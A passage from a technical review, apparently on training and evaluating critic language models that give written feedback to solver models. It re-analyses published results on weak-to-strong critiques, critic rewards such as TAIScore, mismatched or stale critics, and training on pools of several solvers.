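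Wu and colleagues had three small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer about 15,000 mathematics problems five times each. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the kinds of failure in the wrong answers and wrote a critique of each answer. A larger Qwen2.5 model attempted new problems with up to five of these failures and their critiques in its prompt. One version of the method used examples of the most common failures in the model family. The other first asked the solver to predict what might go wrong on the new problem.

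GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques here, not the small models, and the solver received the advice before attempting the problem. The experiment therefore tests whether a weak model's mistakes are useful to a stronger one. That is a more modest claim than saying the weak model's critiques are useful.

With five correct worked examples, the 32-billion-parameter solver scored 55.3% on MATH and the 72-billion-parameter solver scored 80.5%. With five examples of the family's common failures, each with a critique, they scored 59.2% and 84.0%. The gains were similar, at 3.9 and 3.5 points, but the larger solver's errors fell by 18% and the smaller one's by 9%. For the 32-billion-parameter solver, a majority vote over seven answers scored 58.6% and used 44% more tokens.

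The choice of failures made the difference. With critiqued failures picked at random, the score on MATH was only 53.1%, lower than with ordinary worked examples. (The paper attributes this comparison to the 72-billion-parameter solver, but the scores match those of the 32-billion-parameter one.)

The starting scores are a reason for caution. With no examples in the prompt, Wu and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter solver scored 63.2% on MATH, while Xi and colleagues measured 79.14% for Qwen2.5-72B on 500 problems from the same test. An unusually low starting score leaves more room for any prompt change to help.

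### Does the choice of critic matter less for a stronger solver?

If a stronger solver needs less specific advice, the choice of critic should matter less. Tabassum and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 with three untrained critics from other model families: Codestral-2508, which specialises in code; Llama-3.3-70B, a general model; and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The solvers tried 167 problems from the finals of ICPC, a university programming competition, and could revise each program up to three times.

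| Solver | Solved at first | With Codestral | With Llama | With DeepSeek-R1 | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15 | 31 | 34 | 38 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 85 | 87 | 90 | 5 |

The difference between the best and worst critics, relative to the lowest score in each row, is 22.6% for GPT-4 and 5.9% for GPT-5. Tabassum and colleagues infer that better critiques partly compensate for a weak solver, but that this effect levels off with a stronger one.

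Most of the contrast comes from the different denominators, 31 and 85. Only programs that fail receive a critique, so the fix rate is a better measure. GPT-4 failed 152 problems at first and eventually solved between 10.5% and 15.1% of them, depending on the critic. GPT-5 failed 128 and eventually solved between 35.9% and 39.8%. The gap between the best and worst critics was therefore similar for the two models, at 4.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.9 for GPT-5.

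On a second set of 200 problems, from the Codeforces website, the gap between the best and worst critics was instead slightly larger for GPT-5 than for GPT-4. The best critic led to ten more corrected programs than the worst for GPT-5, and nine more for GPT-4. None of the differences between critics on these problems was statistically significant. So these experiments give little reason to think that the choice of critic matters less for stronger solvers.

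The setting suits weak critics because the process stops as soon as a program passes, so a critic cannot spoil a correct one. The critics also received the failing test and the expected output whenever the judging site revealed them. Codestral and Llama are almost certainly weaker at programming than GPT-5, yet GPT-5 more than doubled its score with either one as its critic. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the critiques, because no run had GPT-5 revise its programs using the test details alone.

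### What training adds

In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues trained the solver on a weak model's critiques so that the solver could keep the benefit without a critic. The solver wrote eight answers to each training question, the weak model critiqued each answer, and the solver revised the answer. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

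The solver then goes through its first answer again in two copies, only one of which sees the critique. At each token, both copies assign probabilities to what could come next, and training pulls the copy without the critique towards the other. Write φ for the solver's parameters and D for the set of surviving examples. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y',c)\in D}\ \sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x,y'_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\bar{\pi}_\phi(\cdot\mid x,c,y'_{<t})\Big)$$

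where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, y′ with the subscript <t is the first answer up to token t, and the bar marks the copy that stays fixed. If a critique mentions a missing boundary case, the copy that sees it should find the words that skip the case less likely, and the other copy learns to do the same. The solver writes new answers before each round, so the critiques keep up with its changing mistakes.

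Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.60% to 68.74% without a critic at test time. On 121 GPQA questions, Qwen3-4B's average rose from 38.22% to 42.67% after training on critiques from Qwen3-1.7B. Each of the higher scores comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test questions. The last IFEval checkpoint scored almost as well, at 68.69%, but the last GPQA checkpoint scored 39.26%, losing about three quarters of the gain.

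The larger difficulty is that the filter needs the correct answers, so it would not work on the tasks Jin and colleagues want a method for, where a weak supervisor can't tell which answers are right. They also did not train a solver on the same questions with the same answer check but no critiques, so we don't know how much the critiques themselves contributed.

Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B averaged 65.55% over eight benchmarks after learning partly from a weaker model's revisions, compared with 63.75% after ordinary GRPO. But the weaker model only wrote the revisions, using automatic critiques that stated the correct answer, so the result does not show that a weak model can find faults in a stronger model's work.

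Another of their experiments bears on whether training can make up for a critic's small size. They trained a 7-billion-parameter solver with critiques from one of three models. The solver averaged 47.08% with critiques from GPT-4o, 46.79% with Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) and 47.98% with DeepCritic-7B, which had itself been trained to critique. After GRPO without critiques, it averaged 41.18%. The trained critic therefore did at least as well as a general model almost 60 times its size. However, it had as many parameters as the solver, so it was probably not the weaker of the two.

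## How much is lost when a critic was trained to advise a different solver?

A critic capable enough to help can still give advice that a particular solver can't carry out. The table gives the individual results from Kim and colleagues' comparisons of larger and smaller untrained models on 1,000 WritingBench tasks. Each row shows the change in score, on a ten-point scale, when a larger model replaced either the critic or the solver.

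| Model replaced | Draft written by | Quality of the critique | How fully the revision followed it | Improvement over the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-4B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-8B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Critic, 8B to 70B | Llama-3.2-3B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Critic, 8B to 70B | Llama-3.1-8B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
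| Solver, 4B to 32B | Qwen3-4B | same critique | +1.30 | +0.38 |
| Solver, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-8B | same critique | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Solver, 3B to 70B | Llama-3.2-3B | same critique | +1.76 | +0.56 |
| Solver, 8B to 70B | Llama-3.1-8B | same critique | +1.09 | +0.32 |

On average, a larger critic added 0.09 points of improvement and a larger solver added 0.39. Some of that gap comes from unequal increases in size, such as the jump from a 3B solver to a 70B one. With equal increases the gap is smaller, but solver size still mattered two to three times as much as critic size. For drafts by Qwen3-8B, going from an 8B to a 32B critic added 0.09 points, and the same increase in solver size added 0.31. For drafts by Llama-3.1-8B, going from 8B to 70B added 0.15 points for the critic and 0.32 for the solver.

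Even these figures may exaggerate how much better a larger solver uses advice. A 32B model can improve an 8B model's draft by writing better, whatever the critique says, and Kim and colleagues did not have the larger solvers revise the drafts without a critique. The scores for following the critique are better evidence, because they measure only whether the revision made the requested changes.

One of the paper's paired examples is a birthday love poem of 12 to 16 lines. The 8B critic told Qwen3-8B to tighten wordy lines, replace stock metaphors about rivers and the sky, and return to an earlier image at the end. The solver made these changes and scored 8.25 for following the critique. The 32B critic asked for 12 to 14 lines of varied length, a progression through the seasons and a quiet ending. The revised poem had 17 lines, kept several clichés, never developed the seasons and ended on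 a cosmic declaration. It scored 3.00, although the judge had rated the 32B critique higher. In another example, the larger critic asked for exact differences in charging speed between two pairs of earbuds, which the solver probably could not look up. Kim and colleagues picked these examples, like the martial-arts story, because the larger critic's advice had failed.

The solver also mattered more than the critic on tasks with checkable answers. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, paired 13 open models in every combination, including each model with itself. The tasks were olympiad mathematics, competitive programming, language puzzles and grid puzzles. A solver had up to ten attempts and received a critique after each wrong one. Depending on the task, the solver's identity explained 77.1% to 96.5% of the variation in gains, compared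 with 1.3% to 12.4% for the critic's.

Part of the solver's share reflects skill at retrying rather than at using advice. Solvers that retried without critiques gained about half as much as they did with their best critic. The choice of critic still matters, even though the critic's share is small. For each solver, the best of the 13 critics added 9 to 17 points over retrying alone, although picking the best critic after seeing the scores overstates the benefit. The best critic was often not the best problem-solver. In 29% to 41% of comparisons between two critics for the same solver, the critic that solved fewer problems on its own first attempts led to better results.

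If some critics suit particular solvers especially well, the effect should appear in the variation left after accounting for the solver and the critic separately. The published ranges imply that this remainder is at least 10.5% on one task and at most 2.2% on another, and some of it is chance. So among untrained models, how well a critic suits a particular solver seems to matter little. Training could change that, because it can reward a critic for suiting one solver.

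### A reward that depends on what the solver can do

Kim and colleagues built such a reward, which they call TAIScore, for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. For each of the critic's four critiques of a draft, a judge model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, draft, critique and revision together. It answers four questions, each with a score from 1 to 10:

1. Does the critique identify a real and important weakness, in terms specific enough to act on?
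2. Did the solver do what the critique asked?
3. Did the revision improve the aspect that the critique was about?
4. Did the critique and the revision stay faithful to the original task?

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the GRPO reward. No formula combines the four answers, but the judge writes them first, so they are in its context when it scores. Its instructions call for a low score if the revision improved for reasons unrelated to the critique.

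The question about whether the solver followed the advice ties the critic most closely to its solver. A plan to redesign the whole poem might score well for identifying weaknesses but lose points if the solver carried out only parts of it. With a stronger solver, the same plan could earn a high reward. Over many drafts, the critic should learn to ask for changes that its own solver can make.

Kim and colleagues compared TAIScore with two simpler rewards. In one, the judge rated only the critique and never saw the revision. In the other, it saw only the draft and the revision, and gave 1 if the revision was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it was worse. They had Qwen3-8B revise its WritingBench drafts using critiques from each of the resulting critics, and scored the revisions out of 100.

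| Reward used to train the critic | Gain over the first draft | Gain beyond revising without a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the critique alone | +1.90 | +0.93 |
| Whether the revision was better | +2.11 | +1.14 |
| TAIScore | +2.78 | +1.81 |

After subtracting the gain from revising without a critique, the critic rewarded only for critique quality produced about half the gain of the TAIScore critic. The quality-only reward could not favour advice that Qwen3-8B can easily carry out, so this half probably comes from advice that is good for solvers in general. The other half is more likely to depend on the solver.

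However, TAIScore may have outperformed the better-or-worse reward simply because its ten-point scale produces fewer ties. If all four revisions beat the draft, the better-or-worse reward gives every critique the same score, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. Finer scores can't be the only thing that matters, though, because the reward for critique quality averages six ten-point ratings and still did worst.

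TAIScore also depends on its judge's preferences, but a second judge largely agreed with the first. Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 revisions with the same instructions and ranked pairs of critiques the same way as the original judge 77.9% of the time, excluding ties.

### Three critics for the same solver

To measure the loss from switching solvers, Kim and colleagues trained three critics from Qwen3-8B with the same reward and training budget. Only the training solver differed: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B. They then used each critic to improve Qwen3-8B.

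Each critic commented on Qwen3-8B's drafts for 9,000 tasks, and Qwen3-8B revised them. A judge that never saw the critiques picked out the revisions that were better than the drafts. The researchers sampled 6,000 of these draft-revision pairs for each critic and used them to retrain Qwen3-8B with DPO, which teaches it to write more like the revisions from the start. The scores below are for the retrained solver writing without a critic. The table also includes an untrained gpt-oss-120B critic that went through the same procedure.

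| Critic behind the revisions | Retrained Qwen3-8B's score | Gain | Share of the matched critic's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before retraining) | 72.33 | | |
| Trained with Llama-3.2-3B | 74.62 | +2.29 | 63% |
| Trained with Qwen3-4B | 75.08 | +2.75 | 76% |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 | +3.08 | 85% |
| Trained with Qwen3-8B (matched) | 75.96 | +3.63 | 100% |

If the whole gain is credited to critic training, critics trained with another solver lost between a quarter and a third of it, or slightly more. But training can't account for the whole gain, because an untrained Qwen3-8B critic would also have led to some useful revisions. Kim and colleagues did not test one. If an untrained critic had brought the solver to 74.0, for example, the two critics trained with another solver would have kept only 32% and 55% of what training added.

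The retraining step probably also hides some of the loss. A poor critic leads to more bad revisions, but the judge throws those out before the solver learns from them. The other critics' scores fit this explanation. When Qwen3-8B revised its drafts directly, the matched critic beat gpt-oss-120B by 1.29 points, but after retraining it led by only 0.55. Its leads over the critics trained with the two simpler rewards shrank too. The gaps of 0.88 and 1.34 points might have been wider if solvers had used the mismatched critics' advice directly.

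The experiment also doesn't show which difference between the solvers caused the loss. Llama-3.2-3B is both smaller than Qwen3-8B and from another family, so either difference could explain why the critic trained with it lost more. The critic trained with Qwen3-4B had a smaller loss even though that solver is from the same family as Qwen3-8B, which suggests that size or ability matters by itself. The experiment didn't include a critic trained with a solver from another family that was similar in size to Qwen3-8B, or with a solver stronger than Qwen3-8B.

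Both mismatched solvers are weaker than the one the critics had to help, so the loss may come from training with a weaker solver rather than from the mismatch itself. If a weak solver often fails to carry out good advice, the critic receives low scores for good critiques and learns less. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B would then be the best choice for every solver. Testing the critics on Qwen3-4B too would show whether the one trained with Qwen3-4B does best there. Agrawal and colleagues swapped advisors between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each solver did better with its own. That makes the mismatch the more likely explanation for at least part of the loss here.

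The gap of 0.88 points is suggestive, but it could still be due to chance because each critic was trained only once. The matched critic's scores vary by only about 0.12 points across three sets of answers from one retrained solver, but that figure doesn't include the variation from training the critic and the solver again.

The untrained gpt-oss-120B critic did better than both mismatched critics, and only the matched critic beat it. A group that wants to improve Qwen3-8B but only has a critic trained with a smaller solver might therefore do better to prompt a large model, if it can run a critic about fifteen times the size.

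The critics trained by Gandhi and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues helped unseen solvers more, on average, than they helped the solvers used in training. But neither team rewarded a critic for suiting one particular solver.

### When the solver keeps learning

A solver can also change through its own training, so Kim and colleagues alternated between training the critic and training the solver. After three rounds, Qwen3-8B scored 76.72 on WritingBench, compared with 75.96 when they trained the critic only once. In a blind comparison on 50 tasks, human annotators preferred the alternating version's text on 36 and the other version's on 5, and most of the rest were ties.

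The improvement looks real, but it may have causes other than the adapting critic. The critic that was trained once produced 6,000 pairs from the original solver's drafts, and the solver learned from them in a single update. The alternating version gave the solver three updates of 2,000 pairs each, drawn from new drafts each time, so the solver trained on mistakes it was still making. It also replaced DPO's frozen copy of the solver before every update, which allowed the solver to change more in total. Either difference could have raised the score even if the critic had stayed the same. Testing this would require a run with three solver updates and a critic trained only once, which is missing.

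*No More Stale Feedback* has a closer comparison, with solvers that shop online, complete household tasks, run simulated science experiments and search for answers. Freezing the critic while leaving the rest of the training unchanged lowered Qwen3-4B's final score in all four settings, by 8.3 points on average. (The paper gives 9.25, which doesn't match its own scores.) Qwen2.5-7B lost 6.0 points. In the science experiments, both solvers scored at least nine points lower with the frozen critic than with ordinary GRPO without a critic.

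But the researchers appear to have frozen the critic before any training, so it was unskilled as well as out of date. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) also reports that the gains from a fixed critic soon level off, but that critic was also a pretrained model with no critic training. Freezing a critic halfway through its training would help separate the effect of being out of date from the effect of being unskilled.

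Some of the evidence in *No More Stale Feedback* suggests that critiques go out of date. In the shopping task, the solver with the frozen critic did well early on but fell behind later, whereas a critic that was merely unskilled should have held it back from the start. When the critic trained alongside the solver, general guidance fell from 62% of its shopping critiques to 9%, while critiques that pinpointed a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. This suggests that a more practised solver needs more precise advice, although the critic's own growing skill could have produced the same shift.

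Polezhaev and colleagues used GRPO to train the solver, Qwen3-4B, on questions that require several searches, until it stopped improving. They then trained a new critic with this updated solver and compared it with critics trained with the original Qwen3-4B. The table gives the percentage of questions the updated solver answered correctly.

| Critic | Supplied passages | Gain | Wikipedia | Gain |
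|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | | 19.7 | |
| Trained with the original solver | 51.7 | +2.0 | 24.4 | +4.8 |
| Trained with the updated solver | 63.6 | +13.9 | 23.4 | +3.7 |

With supplied passages, the old critic raised the original solver's score by 25.3 points. It raised the updated solver's score by 2.0 points, which is less than the standard error of either score. The new critic, matched to the updated solver, raised its score by 13.9 points, so the updated solver still had plenty of room to improve and could use advice. The old critic's gain was only 14% of the new critic's, a much larger loss than in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

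The difference comes mainly from what the critics told the solver, not when they told it. The solver makes its first request before it has read any advice, so that request should come at about the same point with either critic.

The old critic's advice had probably become redundant. Before its own training, Qwen3-4B scored 46.9% with the old critic's help, and afterwards it scored 49.7% without help. The critic and the solver's training may have taught much the same lessons about searching. This would also explain why the same critic helped Kimi K3 more, as well as Qwen3.8-27B, whose starting score was close to the updated solver's. Those models are larger, but they had not practised these questions with Polezhaev and colleagues' training method, so the lessons were still useful to them.

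On Wikipedia searches, the two critics did about equally well, given standard errors of nearly two points on each gain. The new critic and the updated solver had both trained only with supplied passages, while the old critic in this comparison had presumably practised Wikipedia searches. That practice may have made up for the old critic's lack of experience with the updated solver. Polezhaev and colleagues did not test an untrained critic with the updated solver in either setting, so it is unknown how much of the new critic's 13.9 points came from training.

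In these experiments, training the solver further on the same task reduced the critic's usefulness more than switching to a larger solver from another company did. A group that keeps training its solver on one task may therefore have to retrain the critic, even if the solver's name, size and family stay the same.

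## Do critics overfit to one solver's errors, and does training on several solvers help?

A critic trained on one solver's mistakes may learn which mistakes that solver tends to make instead of how to check its work. For example, if the solver's programs usually fail on edge cases, such as an empty list or the largest permitted number, the critic could learn to warn about edge cases every time without reading the program.

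In this invented example, the training solver gets 40 of 100 programs right. Edge cases cause 54 of its 60 failures, and a wrong algorithm causes the other 6. An unseen solver gets 80 of 100 programs right, and edge cases cause 4 of its 20 failures. One critic always warns about edge cases. The other reads the program, finds the real fault in 80% of incorrect programs and approves every correct one. Both solvers fix half of the faults that a critic correctly names, and they break 5% of the correct programs that a critic warns about.

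| Solver | Critic | Fixed | Broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training solver | Always warns about edge cases | 27 | 2 | +25 |
| Training solver | Reads the program | 24 | 0 | +24 |
| Unseen solver | Always warns about edge cases | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Unseen solver | Reads the program | 8 | 0 | +8 |

On the training solver's work, the blanket warning scores slightly higher than careful reading and is much easier to learn. Testing the critic on new problems would not reveal the habit if the same solver attempted them. *TraceForge* (2026) reports a related failure in a critic that only had to tell real reasoning from generated reasoning. Within a few hundred training steps, the critic, which was smaller than the generator, learned shortcuts that scored well on held-out examples but gave the generator nothing to learn from.

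Attaching critiques to the wrong programs would show whether a critic is only giving a blanket warning, because such a warning would work just as well on any program. Kim and colleagues' writing critic passed this kind of test, since mismatched critiques did worse than no critique at all.

### Habits in real critics and verifiers

Before training, Gandhi and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter critic had a habit much like the one in the example, though it had not learned it from any solver. Of the 354 errors it reported, 330 were failures to verify the work, and it usually recommended running a test script. Imitation training seems to have removed the habit, since the trained critic agreed fairly well with its teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, on which of the twelve kinds of error had occurred. The agreement score was 0.74 out of 1 overall and 0.91 for repeated steps.

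Training on a narrow range of errors can also make a critic worse. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025; not the *RefCritic* team) trained Qwen2.5-72B to critique math solutions. In their method, SCRIT, the model writes example critiques with a correct reference solution in view, ending each with a corrected solution. The model then checks each correction, and SCRIT uses only the critiques whose corrections pass to train it to critique without the reference.

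For comparison, they trained another critic on correct solutions into which a model had inserted errors, mostly simple arithmetic slips or confused variables. As the training set grew to 170,000 examples, the share of this critic's corrections that were right fell to 49.0%. The untrained model scored 53.0% and SCRIT reached 58.3%. The inserted errors may not explain the whole loss, because the two methods also produced their example critiques differently.

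Neither experiment shows a critic overfitting to one solver. The closest evidence comes from verifiers, which score a solution without commenting on it. This evidence is indirect because a solver doesn't have to understand or act on a score, as it does a critique. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares two verifiers built on the same Llama model. One was trained on a Mistral model's solutions, which averaged 237 tokens, and the other on a DeepSeek model's, which averaged 333.

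When these verifiers guided a Llama solver step by step, the Mistral-trained one gave high scores to short solutions, which led the solver to wrong answers. The DeepSeek-trained one led it to longer solutions with correct answers. The Mistral-trained verifier may have learned that good solutions are about as long as Mistral's. But this was a preliminary case study, and the two verifiers' training solutions differed in more than length.

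### Where several solvers can enter training

Researchers can use several models at any of three points when training a critic. In an answer pool, several solvers write the answers the critic criticises, so it sees a wider range of mistakes. In a revision pool, several solvers revise their work using the critiques, which discourages advice that only one solver can follow. In a critique pool, several models write the example critiques that the critic imitates. This may improve the examples, but it does not by itself show the critic new mistakes or test its advice on more solvers.

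Many studies combine these kinds of pool. Yu and colleagues used four LLaMA solvers for both answers and revisions. Gandhi and colleagues drew answers from two coding agents, and SCRIT drew them from seven models. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used all three kinds of pool.

If each solver revises its own answers, the objective for a pool of K solvers is a weighted sum of the single-solver objectives:

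$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{pool}}(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y'\sim\pi_k(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_{c}Q_\theta(c\mid x,y')\sum_{y}\pi_k(y\mid x,y',c)\,R(y)\Big],\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k=1$$

Here π_k is solver k and w_k is its weight. In the edge-case example, weighting the two solvers equally makes the blanket warning worth (25 − 2)/2 = 11.5 and careful reading worth (24 + 8)/2 = 16. Careful reading is worth more whenever the second solver has more than one eleventh of the weight, so even a small share of a different solver's work can remove the incentive for a bad habit.

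Training on a pool of solvers doesn't guarantee a general critic, however, because the critic may recognise which solver wrote each answer. It could then warn the first solver about edge cases and read only the second solver's programs carefully, which would earn (25 + 8)/2 = 16.5, slightly more than reading everything. The critic might then apply a habit it learned for one solver to any new solver that writes in a similar style. So good results on every solver in the pool don't show that the critic will help a solver outside it.

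A solver's influence on training can also differ from its chosen weight, because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both passes and failures. If a solver passes half the time regardless of the critique, 87.5% of groups of four contain both, compared with only about 18.5% if it passes 95% of the time. With equal weights, the weaker solver would supply almost five times as many informative groups, so the critic would learn mostly from the weaker solver's mistakes. Researchers who want a critic for strong solvers may need to give those solvers extra weight or harder problems.

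### Why each GRPO group needs the same solver

If different solvers revise within one GRPO group, the comparison mixes critique quality with solver ability. Suppose a weak solver passes 20% of the time and a strong one 80%, and a useful critique raises either pass rate by 20 percentage points. The weak solver happens to get two useful critiques, and the strong solver gets two empty ones. The scores below are averages over many revisions.

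| Critique | Revised by | Score | Advantage | Score if the weak solver revises all four | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Weak solver | 0.4 | −1 | 0.4 | +1 |
| Useful | Weak solver | 0.4 | −1 | 0.4 | +1 |
| Empty | Strong solver | 0.8 | +1 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Empty | Strong solver | 0.8 | +1 | 0.2 | −1 |

When a group mixes solvers, training makes the empty critiques more likely and the useful ones less likely. Using the weak solver for the whole group reverses the sign of every advantage, so training favors the useful critiques. Using the strong solver for all four revisions would also rank the critiques correctly, with scores of 1.0 for the useful ones and 0.8 for the empty ones.

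Assigning solvers at random would make these mistakes cancel out over many groups, but only slowly. In this example, the difference between the solvers contributes nine times as much variance to the scores as the difference between the critiques. It is simpler to use one solver per group and change solvers between groups.

Alternatively, every solver in the pool can revise after every critique, and the critic can learn from the average score. This takes more compute but directly rewards advice that works for several solvers. Lan and colleagues used this approach to choose pairs of critiques for training. Four 7-billion-parameter models each wrote eight revisions for every critique, and they kept a pair only if the preferred critique had the higher average score over its 32 revisions.

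### Critics trained on one coding agent or two

A direct test of whether training on several solvers makes critics more general would hold one solver out. Researchers would train one critic on all the remaining solvers and a separate critic on each of them alone, using the same number of examples for every critic, then test all the critics on the held-out solver. No published study appears to have done this. Yu and colleagues tested on an unseen solver but had no single-solver critics for comparison.

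The closest test is by Gandhi and colleagues, who trained critics to imitate critiques of attempts by CWM-32B, by a Qwen agent, or by both. The table shows how many of SWE-Bench Verified's 500 bugs two agents resolved with each critic, and the mean gain over working without one.

| Critic size | Attempts used in training | Qwen3-Next-80B | Qwen3-32B | Mean gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | | 100 | 44 | |
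| 8B | CWM only | 118 | 57 | 3.1 |
| 8B | Qwen only | 131 | 53 | 4.0 |
| 8B | Both | 126 | 69 | 5.1 |
| 4B | Qwen only | 123 | 54 | 3.3 |
| 4B | Both | 121 | 57 | 3.4 |

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that training on several agents' attempts helps more overall across diverse agents. But for the 8B critic, training on both Qwen's and CWM's attempts has a mean advantage of only 5.5 bugs out of 500 over training on Qwen's alone, and 10 over training on CWM's alone. For the 4B critic, the advantage over Qwen alone is half a bug. If every attempt is treated as independent, the 8B critic's advantage over Qwen alone is about 0.6 standard errors. The comparison is probably more precise than that because the critics were tested on the same bugs, but not precise enough to show whether adding CWM's attempts helps.

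The mixed corpus was also roughly twice as large as the CWM corpus, because it added a comparable number of examples from the Qwen agent to the 4,532 from CWM. The extra examples alone might have produced the gain. In SCRIT's experiments, performance rose fastest over the first 20,000 examples, and both corpora are smaller than that. A fairer comparison would keep the total at 4,532 examples, half from each agent.

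It is unclear which Qwen agent supplied the attempts. The paper's discussion of this comparison names Qwen3-8B, but its description of the training data names Qwen3-Next-80B. The results fit Qwen3-Next-80B better, since it did best with the Qwen-only critics at both sizes. If Qwen3-Next-80B was the source, the Qwen-only critics had trained on attempts from one of the two test agents, while no critic had seen Qwen3-32B.

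The 8B results then look like mild overfitting. Training on Qwen attempts instead of CWM attempts helped Qwen3-Next-80B resolve 13 more bugs, but Qwen3-32B resolved 4 fewer. With an untrained 8B critic, Qwen3-32B resolved 50 bugs. Training on Qwen attempts alone added only 3 for this unseen agent, compared with 28 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Training on both sources added 19 for Qwen3-32B and 23 for Qwen3-Next-80B. This much larger gain on the unfamiliar agent, with a slightly smaller one on the familiar agent, is what we would expect if combining sources reduces overfitting.

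The 4B critics show the same pattern much more weakly. When CWM attempts were added to the critic's training data, Qwen3-Next-80B fixed two fewer bugs and Qwen3-32B fixed three more. Both test agents are Qwen models, so the comparison also can't show whether training on several solvers helps a critic transfer to another model family. The same team's tests with six agents include other families, but only with critics trained on both sources.

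### Seven sources of mathematics solutions

SCRIT provides a better-controlled comparison, though of a different skill. Its usual training data contained solutions from seven models made by DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen. Tang and colleagues trained one critic on 10,000 examples from all seven models and seven other critics on 10,000 examples each from a single model, keeping everything else the same.

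| Source of the training solutions | Corrections that were right | Error-finding score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained critic | 53.0% | 37.8 |
| All seven models | 56.8% | 40.2 |
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | 56.5% | 39.8 |
| mathstral-7B | 56.0% | 39.2 |
| Mistral-Large | 56.3% | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 56.3% | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.2% | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 56.2% | 40.9 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 55.9% | 40.9 |

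On average, the single-source critics corrected 56.2% of solutions, keeping about 84% of the gain from training on the full pool. All seven scored below the full-pool critic, which might suggest that training on several solvers has a small but real benefit. However, all seven were compared with the same run, so if that run was lucky, they would all look worse. On the error-finding score, which requires the critic to find the first wrong step and give an accurate correction, the single-source critics averaged 40.3, practically the same as the full-pool critic.

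These scores don't measure whether another solver could use the critic's advice, because the critic writes the correction itself. A 72-billion-parameter critic can sometimes succeed by solving the problem afresh instead of understanding the mistake. This is less of a problem for the error-finding score. Some of the solutions in both tests also came from models outside the training pool, so a critic that only recognised one source's errors should have scored poorly. The results are therefore moderate evidence that the choice of source has little effect on how well a critic finds errors in mathematics.

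The choice of training problems seems to matter more than the choice of models that attempt them. Restricting the problems to two datasets lowered the share of corrections that were right by 1.4 points, more than twice the average loss from using solutions from only one model. The share of critiques that passed SCRIT's quality check ranged from 27.1% to 91.8% across datasets, but only from 48.9% to 57.4% across the models that wrote the solutions.

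This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that Qwen and Llama models have different common failures. A kind of mistake that is rare for one model may still appear often enough in 10,000 examples across many problems for a critic to learn from it.

Variety among solvers might matter more when the training data covers only one problem. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models on critiques of 100 solutions to a single mathematics problem. When ten models supplied the solutions, the trained model averaged 42.2% on six mathematics benchmarks. When one model supplied all 100, it averaged 37.6% or 38.7%, depending on which model supplied them. One model probably repeats a few mistakes across 100 attempts at the same problem, whereas ten models would make more kinds. But the benchmarks test how well the trained model solves problems,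 not how well it critiques, so this is only indirect evidence that training on several solvers helps critics.

### Several models writing the critiques

Lan and colleagues' MultiCritique trains a critic on critiques of answers from eleven models, but it is not evidence that more solvers make a better critic. The eleven models answered 10,700 queries, and the researchers chose a low-, a medium- and a high-quality answer to each. Four other models, including GPT-4, then wrote critiques of those answers. GPT-4 sorted each criticism into one of seven quality categories, discarded or repaired the flawed ones, and merged the rest into a single critique for the critic to imitate.

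The researchers varied only which models wrote the training critiques. On mathematics and programming tasks, five solvers revised their answers with the trained critic's help. On average, 20.92% of the revisions were right with a critic trained on merged critiques, compared with 17.52% to 19.00% with critics trained on one model's critiques. GPT-4's editing of the merged critiques may account for some of this advantage, because the single-model critiques did not go through the same process. In the paper's main results, a critic trained on merged critiques reached only 19.33%, so differences of one or two points may depend on details of the training run.

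The researchers did not vary the number of models supplying answers, so the study can't show whether eleven models were better than one. They found that training on answers of all three quality levels worked better than training on only one level. This supports training on answers of varied quality, but a single solver could supply those.

Four models revised answers after each critique, but the researchers compared the filter based on these revisions only with no filter, so the result also doesn't show whether solver variety helps. Reinforcement learning lowered GPT-4's rating of the critiques from 5.71 to 4.84 out of 10 without the filter and raised it to 6.07 with it. Checking critiques by their effect on revisions therefore helped, but a filter based on one solver might have worked as well.

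### Verifiers tested on unfamiliar solvers

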